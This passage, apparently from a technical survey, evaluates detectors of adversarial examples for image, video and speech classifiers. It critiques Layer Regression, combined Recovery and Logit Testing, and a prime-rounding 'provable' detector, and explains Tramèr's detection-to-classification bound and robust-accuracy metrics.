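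Mumcu and Yilmaz's experiments support the claim that the steps of Layer Regression, repeated with suitable layers, produce a working detector for image classifiers, video classifiers and one speech recogniser when the attacker doesn't know about the detector. They call Layer Regression the first universal method for detecting adversarial examples, which is broader than what they tested. They don't show that a detector fitted to one model works on another, or that a threshold still works when the data changes.

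A stricter test of the recipe would fix the layers before looking at the new data. Their experiment on traffic signs comes closest. They kept the layers and slices already chosen for ResNet50 using other images, and fitted a new predictor on a dataset with 43 classes of sign. The AUROC was 0.97 for FGSM, 0.99 for PGD, 0.95 for a patch attack and 0.94 for an attack that uses natural light falling on the sign. The argument for Layer Regression assumes that an attack keeps every pixel close to its original value. The patch and light attacks don't have to do this, which makes their results especially useful. However, the experiment still covers only image classification.

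There is little evidence outside classification. TRAIT covers more tasks than any hidden-layer detector here, but it compares the outputs of earlier versions of a model rather than hidden layers. Yun and colleagues tested Recovery Testing only on image classifiers, and Layer Regression has not been tested on text. Most detectors that use a language model's hidden states depend on labelled attacks or harmful prompts, so their results don't show whether fitting a detector on ordinary inputs alone would be enough.

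The detection results for segmentation come from the uncertainty of the model's output. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) proposes a detector for robots that uses a network's internal features, but it mainly measures the damage an attack does. As the FGSM attack gets stronger, the average overlap between predicted and reference regions falls from 1.00 to 0.10. The paper reports no AUROC or detection rate, and its validation accuracy jumps between 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, which suggests that the validation set has only a few images.

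Depth estimation lacks even that. For retrieval, existing tests check for outliers among the final embeddings and don't compare layers. In speech, the most important missing test is of Layer Regression or Recovery Testing against an attack that makes the recogniser transcribe a sentence the attacker chose.

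## Results against attackers who know the detector, and what theory says

Most of the results so far come from tests against attackers who didn't know a detector was present. An informed attacker must also keep the detection score low, and the resulting inputs may differ greatly from the PGD or Carlini-Wagner images that researchers usually test on. A detector can therefore catch nearly all of those images and still offer little protection against informed attackers.

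### Counting the attacks that get through

Robust accuracy with detection measures that protection. Tramèr treats the classifier and the detector as one function f, which returns either a label or the symbol ⊥ for a refusal. For a perturbation budget ε, robust accuracy with detection is the share of inputs x, with correct label y, that satisfy

$$f(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \in \{y, \bot\} \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

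The system must correctly label the clean input without refusing it, and must either refuse or correctly label every altered version. Without the first condition, a system that refused everything would score 100%.

Yun and colleagues instead start from the inputs that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, and subtract those for which the attack both causes an error and evades the detector. Suppose a classifier labels 92 of 100 images correctly, and the detector wrongly refuses 4 of the 92 before the attack. An informed attack then gets a wrong label past the detector for 30 of the 88 accepted images and 2 of the 4 refused ones. The stricter definition counts the 58 accepted images on which the attack fails, out of all 100, and gives 58%. Yun and colleagues' definition also counts the 2 refused images on which the attack fails, and divides by the 92 correctly labeled images, which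 gives 60 out of 92, or 65%.

An experiment can test only particular attacks, and someone may later find a better one, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value.

AUROC is a poor substitute, even when the attack is a good one. At an FPR of 5%, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 might catch anything from none of the attacks to 84% of them, depending on the shape of its curve. Tramèr left detectors that report only an AUROC out of a survey of published claims for this reason. Error rates at a fixed threshold are more useful, because they give a bound:

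$$1 - \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{FPR} + \text{share of attacks missed} + \text{error rate on clean inputs}$$

The bound is pessimistic because it counts an image twice if the classifier mislabels it and the detector also refuses it. It also holds only for the attacks used to measure the "missed" figure, so if those came from an attacker who didn't know about the detector, it applies only to that attacker.

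AUROC also doesn't depend on how common attacks are, but the share of flagged inputs that are attacks does. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks at an FPR of 5%, then in a million inputs it flags 95 of the 100 attacks and 49,995 of the 999,900 ordinary inputs. Only about 0.2% of the flagged inputs are attacks.

For half of the flagged inputs to be attacks, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%. Even setting a threshold for that rate would take more than 10,500 held-out ordinary inputs under the calibration rule that Yun and colleagues use, and the whole CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000.

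The 95% detection rate also offers less protection than it may seem to, because an attacker can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 14 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

### Ten detectors from 2017

Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial inputs. They measured how much harder each detector made the attack by how much they had to change an image to fool both the classifier and the detector. Five detectors made no difference, three forced slightly larger changes, and two helped only on simple data such as MNIST.

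One of the ten, by Grosse and colleagues, retrains the classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs. A similar scheme trains a separate network to tell clean images from attacked ones. On MNIST, these two caught 98.5% and 98% of Carlini-Wagner attacks when the attacker didn't know about the detector. When the attacker did know, the attack succeeded every time. It changed the digits by an average L2 distance of 2.26 against the retrained classifier and 2.31 against the separate network, compared with 2.05 with no detector. On CIFAR-10, the detectors increased the distance by less than 5%.

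A detector can catch 98% of the inputs from a strong attack and still add almost no protection against an attacker who knows about it. This is the main reason to distrust the AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99 from tests on unaware attackers, whichever layer the detector reads.

Carlini and Wagner also found that the choice of attack objective was critical. The obvious choice often made a detector look far more robust than it was. When researchers fail to break their own detector, the reason may simply be that they used the obvious objective.

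### Layer Regression and the size of the budget

Mumcu and Yilmaz report that Layer Regression's average AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.80 when the attacker knows the detector. It stays near 0.80 as the maximum perturbation rises from 4/255 to 128/255, which is better evidence of a weak test attack than of a robust detector.

A budget of 128/255 allows every change that a budget of 4/255 allows, so the best attack at the larger budget is at least as good as the best attack at the smaller one. At 128/255, each pixel can move by half the brightness range, and most pixels in two photographs differ by less than that. An attacker could therefore turn a picture of a cat into something close to an ordinary picture of a dog. The model's layers would be consistent with each other on such a picture, and Layer Regression would have little to detect. The true worst case at this budget should be near 0.5,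 and a flat curve would be correct only if the best attack at 4/255 already did as well.

An attack can fail to use its full budget simply because its steps are too few or too small. With ten steps of 1/255, no pixel can move by more than 10/255, so raising the limit from 10/255 to 128/255 changes nothing. Whatever the cause here, the 0.80 at large budgets can't be close to the worst case, which makes the 0.80 at small budgets doubtful too.

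Mumcu and Yilmaz suggest making the detector harder to target by shuffling the order in which the slices of the hidden layers enter the predictor. Most of their image detectors read three slices, so the attacker has only six possible orders to guess from.

### The combined score and BEYOND

Yun and colleagues tested their combined Recovery and Logit Testing score more thoroughly. They first attacked a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 with Orthogonal-PGD, which other researchers had designed to evade detectors, and compared their score with BEYOND, which relies on a second model. The figures are robust accuracies as Yun and colleagues define them.

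| Detector | L∞ budget | At 5% FPR | At 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.01 | 75.4% | 99.6% |
| BEYOND | 0.01 | 88.4% | 98.8% |
| Combined score | 8/255 | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| BEYOND | 8/255 | 13.8% | 48.2% |

BEYOND does better at the small budget, about 2.6/255, if its FPR has to stay low. At 8/255 it does much worse. Four older detectors in the same comparison had 0% robust accuracy at 8/255 and a 5% FPR, so both of these are an improvement. The 50% FPR column matters little in practice, because a detector at that setting rejects half of all ordinary images.

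Yun and colleagues then ran PGD against the combined score directly. At 8/255 and a 5% FPR, robust accuracy fell to between 20.7% and 23.4%, more than ten percentage points lower than under Orthogonal-PGD with the same detector, budget and threshold.

Robust accuracy might fall further. The researchers tried weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for the term that lowers the detection score, and robust accuracy was 23.4%, 22.6% and 20.7% respectively. The attack was therefore still improving at the largest weight, although the results at that weight varied a lot between runs. The researchers also reported each weight separately, whereas an attacker could try all three on every image and keep whichever worked.

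At a false positive rate of 25%, the combined score kept 44% to 54% against this attack, compared with a reported 19% for BEYOND. The margin is wide, but the attacks on the two detectors may not have been equally good.

The attacker's task is hard partly because fooling the classifier and evading the detector are conflicting aims. On 1,000 attacked images, Yun and colleagues compared the direction that most increases the classifier's error with the direction that most lowers the Recovery Testing score. The median cosine between them was −0.76, where −1 means exactly opposite directions, so a small step towards one aim tends to undo some progress towards the other. This supports reading hidden layers, but it describes only small steps from images that already fool the classifier, and the attack still got past the detector on more than three quarters of the images.

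They also ran SimBA, an attack that uses no gradients, in case the detector resisted gradient-based attacks only by giving them useless gradients. SimBA cut the undefended classifier's robust accuracy to 5.5%, while the system with the detector kept 97.6% at a 5% false positive rate. But SimBA used only the classifier's outputs and did not target the detection score, so in effect it tested an attacker unaware of the detector. The result therefore can't rule out misleading gradients in the detector.

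The results change greatly when the classifier is adversarially trained, and most of the gap between the combined score and BEYOND disappears. At 8/255 and a 5% FPR, the combined score with an adversarially trained ResNet-110 kept 93.3% to 93.6%. At a 25% FPR, it kept 94% to 95.4%, compared with 93.2% for BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier.

That 93% covers only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. If the classifier gets 85% of clean images right after adversarial training, then at most 79% of all images are both correctly labelled and safe from the attack. The detector may also reject up to 5% of clean images, so robust accuracy by the stricter definition would be between 74% and 79%. This is still by far the best result here for a detector that uses a model's own layers.

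The classifier probably doesn't explain the whole result. Yun and colleagues also list an older detector, by Mao and colleagues, which kept only 75% with an adversarially trained classifier. Adding a detector never lets more attacks through, so if the classifiers were comparable, the classifier alone kept at most 75%, and the combined score accounts for the rest.

Other recent tests against attackers who know the detector are no more reassuring. The verifier in *Learning to Verify* missed more than half of the L∞ attacks at 8/255, and the attacks used to test GraphRectify may have been too weak.

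### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr's theorem, that a robust detector for changes up to ε yields a robust classifier for changes up to ε/2, gives a way to judge such claims without running an attack. The new classifier can't refuse an input, and its robust accuracy is at least as high as the detector's. The construction treats the original system f as a sealed box:

1. Run f on the input received, x′. If f accepts it, output the label.
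2. If f refuses x′, search for any input u within ε/2 of x′ that f accepts, and output f's label for u.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, suppose f is robust up to ε on a clean input x with label y, and an attacker moves x to some x′ at most ε/2 away.

- If f accepts x′, it gives the label y, because x′ is well within ε of x.
- If f refuses x′, the search can't come up empty. The clean input x is itself within ε/2 of x′, and f accepts x.
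- The search may find some other input u first. By the triangle inequality, u is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. Since f is robust up to ε and accepts u, it must label u correctly.

The new classifier therefore correctly classifies every x′ within ε/2 of x. This holds for each input on which f is robust, so the new classifier is robust within ε/2 on at least as large a share of inputs as f is robust on.

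Suppose inputs are numbers on a line, ε is 2, and the clean input is 10, with label A. The detector accepts everything from 9.5 to 10.5 as A and rejects everything else between 8 and 12. An attacker moves the input to 11, which the detector rejects. The new classifier searches from 10 to 12, finds an accepted input such as 10.3, and returns A.

Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, since two flips never turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can also correct one flip by choosing the nearer valid message.

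Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust up to ε. The detector refuses any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2 of it. If an attacker moves x by up to ε to x′, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels this midpoint correctly, because it is robust around x. If the detector accepts x′, then x′ has the same label as the midpoint, so its label is also correct. The detector loses some clean accuracy, because it also refuses clean inputs close to a class boundary.

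Neither proof depends on what the detector takes as input, so the theorem applies equally to detectors that use hidden layers and those that use pixels.

### Fourteen published claims

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. For each one, the claimed error rates give a lower limit on robust accuracy with detection at some ε, and the theorem turns this into a classifier with the same robust accuracy at ε/2. The comparison is with the best classifier available for that smaller budget, as of about 2021. These are some of the detectors that earlier sections described:

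| Detector | Dataset | ε | Claimed, at least | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Noise test (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
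| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

In 12 of the 14 cases, the claim implies a classifier more robust than any that existed, usually by a wide margin. None of the papers claimed such a breakthrough in classification.

JTLA combines measurements from the whole network, and its designers tested it against an informed attacker. On CIFAR-10, they reported an accuracy of 95%, an FPR of at most 20% and a miss rate of at most 19%. These figures imply that a classifier could reach 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56% accuracy under attack at half the budget, where the best classifier managed 10%. On MNIST, their budget was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector could rightly flag. JTLA still appeared to work, so the test attack must have missed this easy option, as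 happened with Layer Regression at 128/255.

The comparison is a little unfair to some of the papers, because many had tested only fixed attacks and Tramèr read their results as estimates of the worst case. But a reader who takes a 98% detection rate as a measure of security is also treating it as a worst-case estimate.

Passing the check doesn't make a claim true, either. The noise test of Roth and colleagues was one of the two that passed, even though Hosseini and colleagues had already defeated it in 2019.

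Certified defences provide some independent support for the factor of two. They come with a proof, for each input, that no change within the budget can succeed, so their figures are lower limits on robust accuracy under any attack within that budget. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in the survey had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. Tramèr is cautious about this comparison because unlimited computation would make certification easier.

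The result of Yun and colleagues with adversarial training passes the same check. A robust accuracy of 74% to 79% at 8/255 implies that a classifier with the same robust accuracy exists at 4/255, and the best classifier in the survey reached 79%. Their headline figure of 93% would have looked impossible without the adjustment for how they count.

### Where the theorem stops

The main gap is computation, because step 2 searches for an accepted input near x′, and no known efficient method is guaranteed to succeed at this for a neural network. With ε at 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take nine positions within ε/2, so an exhaustive search would cover about 10^2,931 images. The theorem therefore allows a good detector to exist even if every practical classifier is poor.

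Tramèr replies that robust classifiers seem to lack data rather than computation, since adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but fails on new ones. The construction needs no more data than the detector did. It also uses its unlimited computation only when classifying, where it presumably helps less than it would in training. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on the current state of the art and isn't a proof. For certain artificial problems, researchers have shown under standard cryptographic assumptions that robust classification is possible but takes too much computation. The theorem doesn't rule out an efficient detector for those problems.

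The proof also doesn't cover adversarial patches, which can change a small region of the picture as much as the attacker likes. A patch's size is the number of adjoining pixels it covers. This isn't a distance in the mathematical sense because it violates the triangle inequality, which the proof relies on. Two small patches in opposite corners are each a small change, but the smallest single patch that covers both is the whole picture.

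The theorem also holds for tasks without class labels, but its converse is weaker. The proof needs only a rule for which outputs are acceptable for a given clean input, so y need not be a class. For a network that estimates distance, the rule might be "within half a metre of the truth". If every altered input that the detector accepts gets an acceptable estimate, then so does the input that the search finds, and the theorem holds unchanged. The converse weakens because errors in distance add up, whereas class labels either match or don't. An estimator accurate to within half a metre therefore yields a detector that guarantees only that estimates on accepted inputs are within a metre and a half of the truth.

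For transcripts and free text, someone must first decide which outputs are acceptable, and comparing outputs is difficult for the same reasons as it is for detectors based on the prediction. Discrete inputs cause a further problem. If an attacker may change one word of a sentence, half that budget allows no change, so the theorem guarantees only a classifier that works on clean sentences. With a budget of four words, it guarantees a classifier that withstands changes to two.

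The theorem doesn't apply to jailbreak detectors. An attacker who writes a harmful request from scratch has no original input to stay close to, so ε is undefined.

### A guarantee built on prime numbers

Against this background, a proof that detection must succeed would be remarkable. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, claim to give the first such guarantees. Their detector compares the hidden-layer values of an image with a rounded copy of its pixels:

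1. Scale each pixel to a whole number from 0 to 10^k and round it to a neighbouring prime, up or down according to a secret bit. With k = 2, a pixel of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so it ends up as 0.37 or 0.41.
2. Find the image's neighbours among reference images twice, once by hidden-layer values and once by rounded pixels. Do this for the eight nearest images and again for three cluster centres.
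3. Measure how much the two neighbourhoods differ in their distances and their class labels. This gives six numbers, which a support vector machine sorts into clean and adversarial.

The measure of difference is the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. It looks for the pairing π between two sets of points that best matches the distances inside one set to the distances inside the other:

$$\mathrm{GW}^2 = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,i',j,j'} \pi_{ij}\,\pi_{i'j'}\,\big(d_Z(z_i, z_{i'}) - d_P(p_j, p_{j'})\big)^2$$

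Here the z are neighbours in the hidden layer and the p are neighbours among the rounded images. If the two sets have the same internal distances, the result is 0.

The idea is that an attack moves an image a long way in the hidden layer, while rounding absorbs the small changes to its pixels. By the paper's own numbers, the rounding is too fine to absorb them. With k = 4, it absorbs changes of at most 0.0018, and one brightness step in an 8-bit image is 0.0039. Primes below 10,000 are never more than 36 apart, so rounding moves a pixel by less than one brightness step. The rounded image is therefore almost identical to the image before rounding and still contains the attack.

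The central theorem puts an upper limit U on the distance for a clean image and a lower limit L on the distance for an attacked one:

$$U = 4\Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\Big)(R_Z + R_P)^2, \qquad L = 2\theta(1-\theta)\,\max(\gamma - D,\, 0)^2$$

K is the number of neighbours. R_Z and R_P bound how far the clean image's neighbours are from it in the two spaces. For the attacked image, γ is the gap in the hidden layer between an inner and an outer group of neighbours, θ is the share in the outer group, and D is the width of the neighbourhood among the rounded images. The theorem states that the clean and attacked distances differ by at least

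$$\tau = \max(L - U,\; L' - U',\; 0)$$

where L′ and U′ are the corresponding limits with the roles of clean and attacked images exchanged. The last entry is the catch. When neither difference is positive, τ is 0, and the theorem states only that two numbers differ by at least nothing.

It is hard for L to exceed U. With eight neighbours split evenly, U is 3.5 times the square of R_Z + R_P, and L is half the square of γ − D, so γ − D has to be more than 2.6 times R_Z + R_P. In an example that Kaul and colleagues plot, γ is 3.567, so even if D were 0, R_Z and R_P would have to add up to less than 1.35. On CIFAR-10, an L2 distance of 1.35 between two images means a typical difference of about six brightness steps per value, so the eight nearest reference photographs would all have to be near-duplicates of the image.

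Another problem is that the limits on how wide an attacked image's neighbourhood can be rely on the assumption that the attack leaves the image's nearest neighbours unchanged. This conflicts with the detector's premise that an attack moves the image from its own class's cluster to another's, where it would have different neighbours.

Kaul and colleagues also state that the margin grows with the square of the attack's budget, so that larger attacks are easier to detect. However, they assume an upper limit on how far an attack moves the hidden-layer values, and growth would need a lower limit. In their own formula, γ shrinks as the attack's possible shift grows, because it equals the gap in the clean neighbourhood minus twice that shift, minus a further 2 if the predicted label changes. If the label changes and the clean gap is 5, a shift of 1 gives a guaranteed γ of 5 − 2 − 2 = 1. A shift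 of 2 gives −1, so the formula no longer guarantees a margin.

The remaining claim is that if the margin is positive and the detector estimates the distance to within a third of the margin, then a threshold between the two limits makes no errors. This is correct but not very informative, because the question was whether the margin is positive.

The experiments are much better than the theory. On CIFAR-10, the detector was at least 95% accurate on 12 of 13 attacks and 85.7% accurate on the other, Gaussian blur. When trained only on FGSM and PGD, it was 93.5% to 97.5% accurate on four attacks. For attacks on two vision-language models, its accuracy was 83% to 91%, but the AUROC was often 0.99, which suggests that the problem was a badly placed threshold more than a poor detection score.

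These results don't confirm the theorem, which covers only nearest neighbours and a simple threshold. With the nearest-neighbour features alone, accuracy was 63% to 76%. The detector reached the high figures only when it also used the cluster centres, and the paper leaves their theory to future work.

It isn't clear that the primes matter. Mean accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 95.7% for every k from 3 to 8, and at k = 8 rounding changes a pixel by at most about two millionths of the brightness range, which is effectively no rounding. Yet replacing prime rounding with uniform rounding lowered accuracy from 94% to 62%. It is hard to see how both results could hold for the same detector unless the uniform rounding was much coarser.

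In the informed test, the attacker knew the detector's design but not its secret bits, and the detector's accuracy was 84% to 90% on three datasets. The secret bits shouldn't protect much, since the rounding does so little. A bigger weakness of the test is that the attacker tried to cause an error while keeping the image's features close to those of the original. This is harder than necessary, because evading the detector requires only features that look ordinary for some class.

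Tramèr's check applies here too. For AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the reported rates imply that the detector misses 3.4% of attacks and wrongly flags about 1% of clean images. If the classifier mislabels 5% of clean images, robust accuracy with detection would be at least 90%. If that accuracy were guaranteed against every attack of that size, it would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 79% for the best classifier in the survey.
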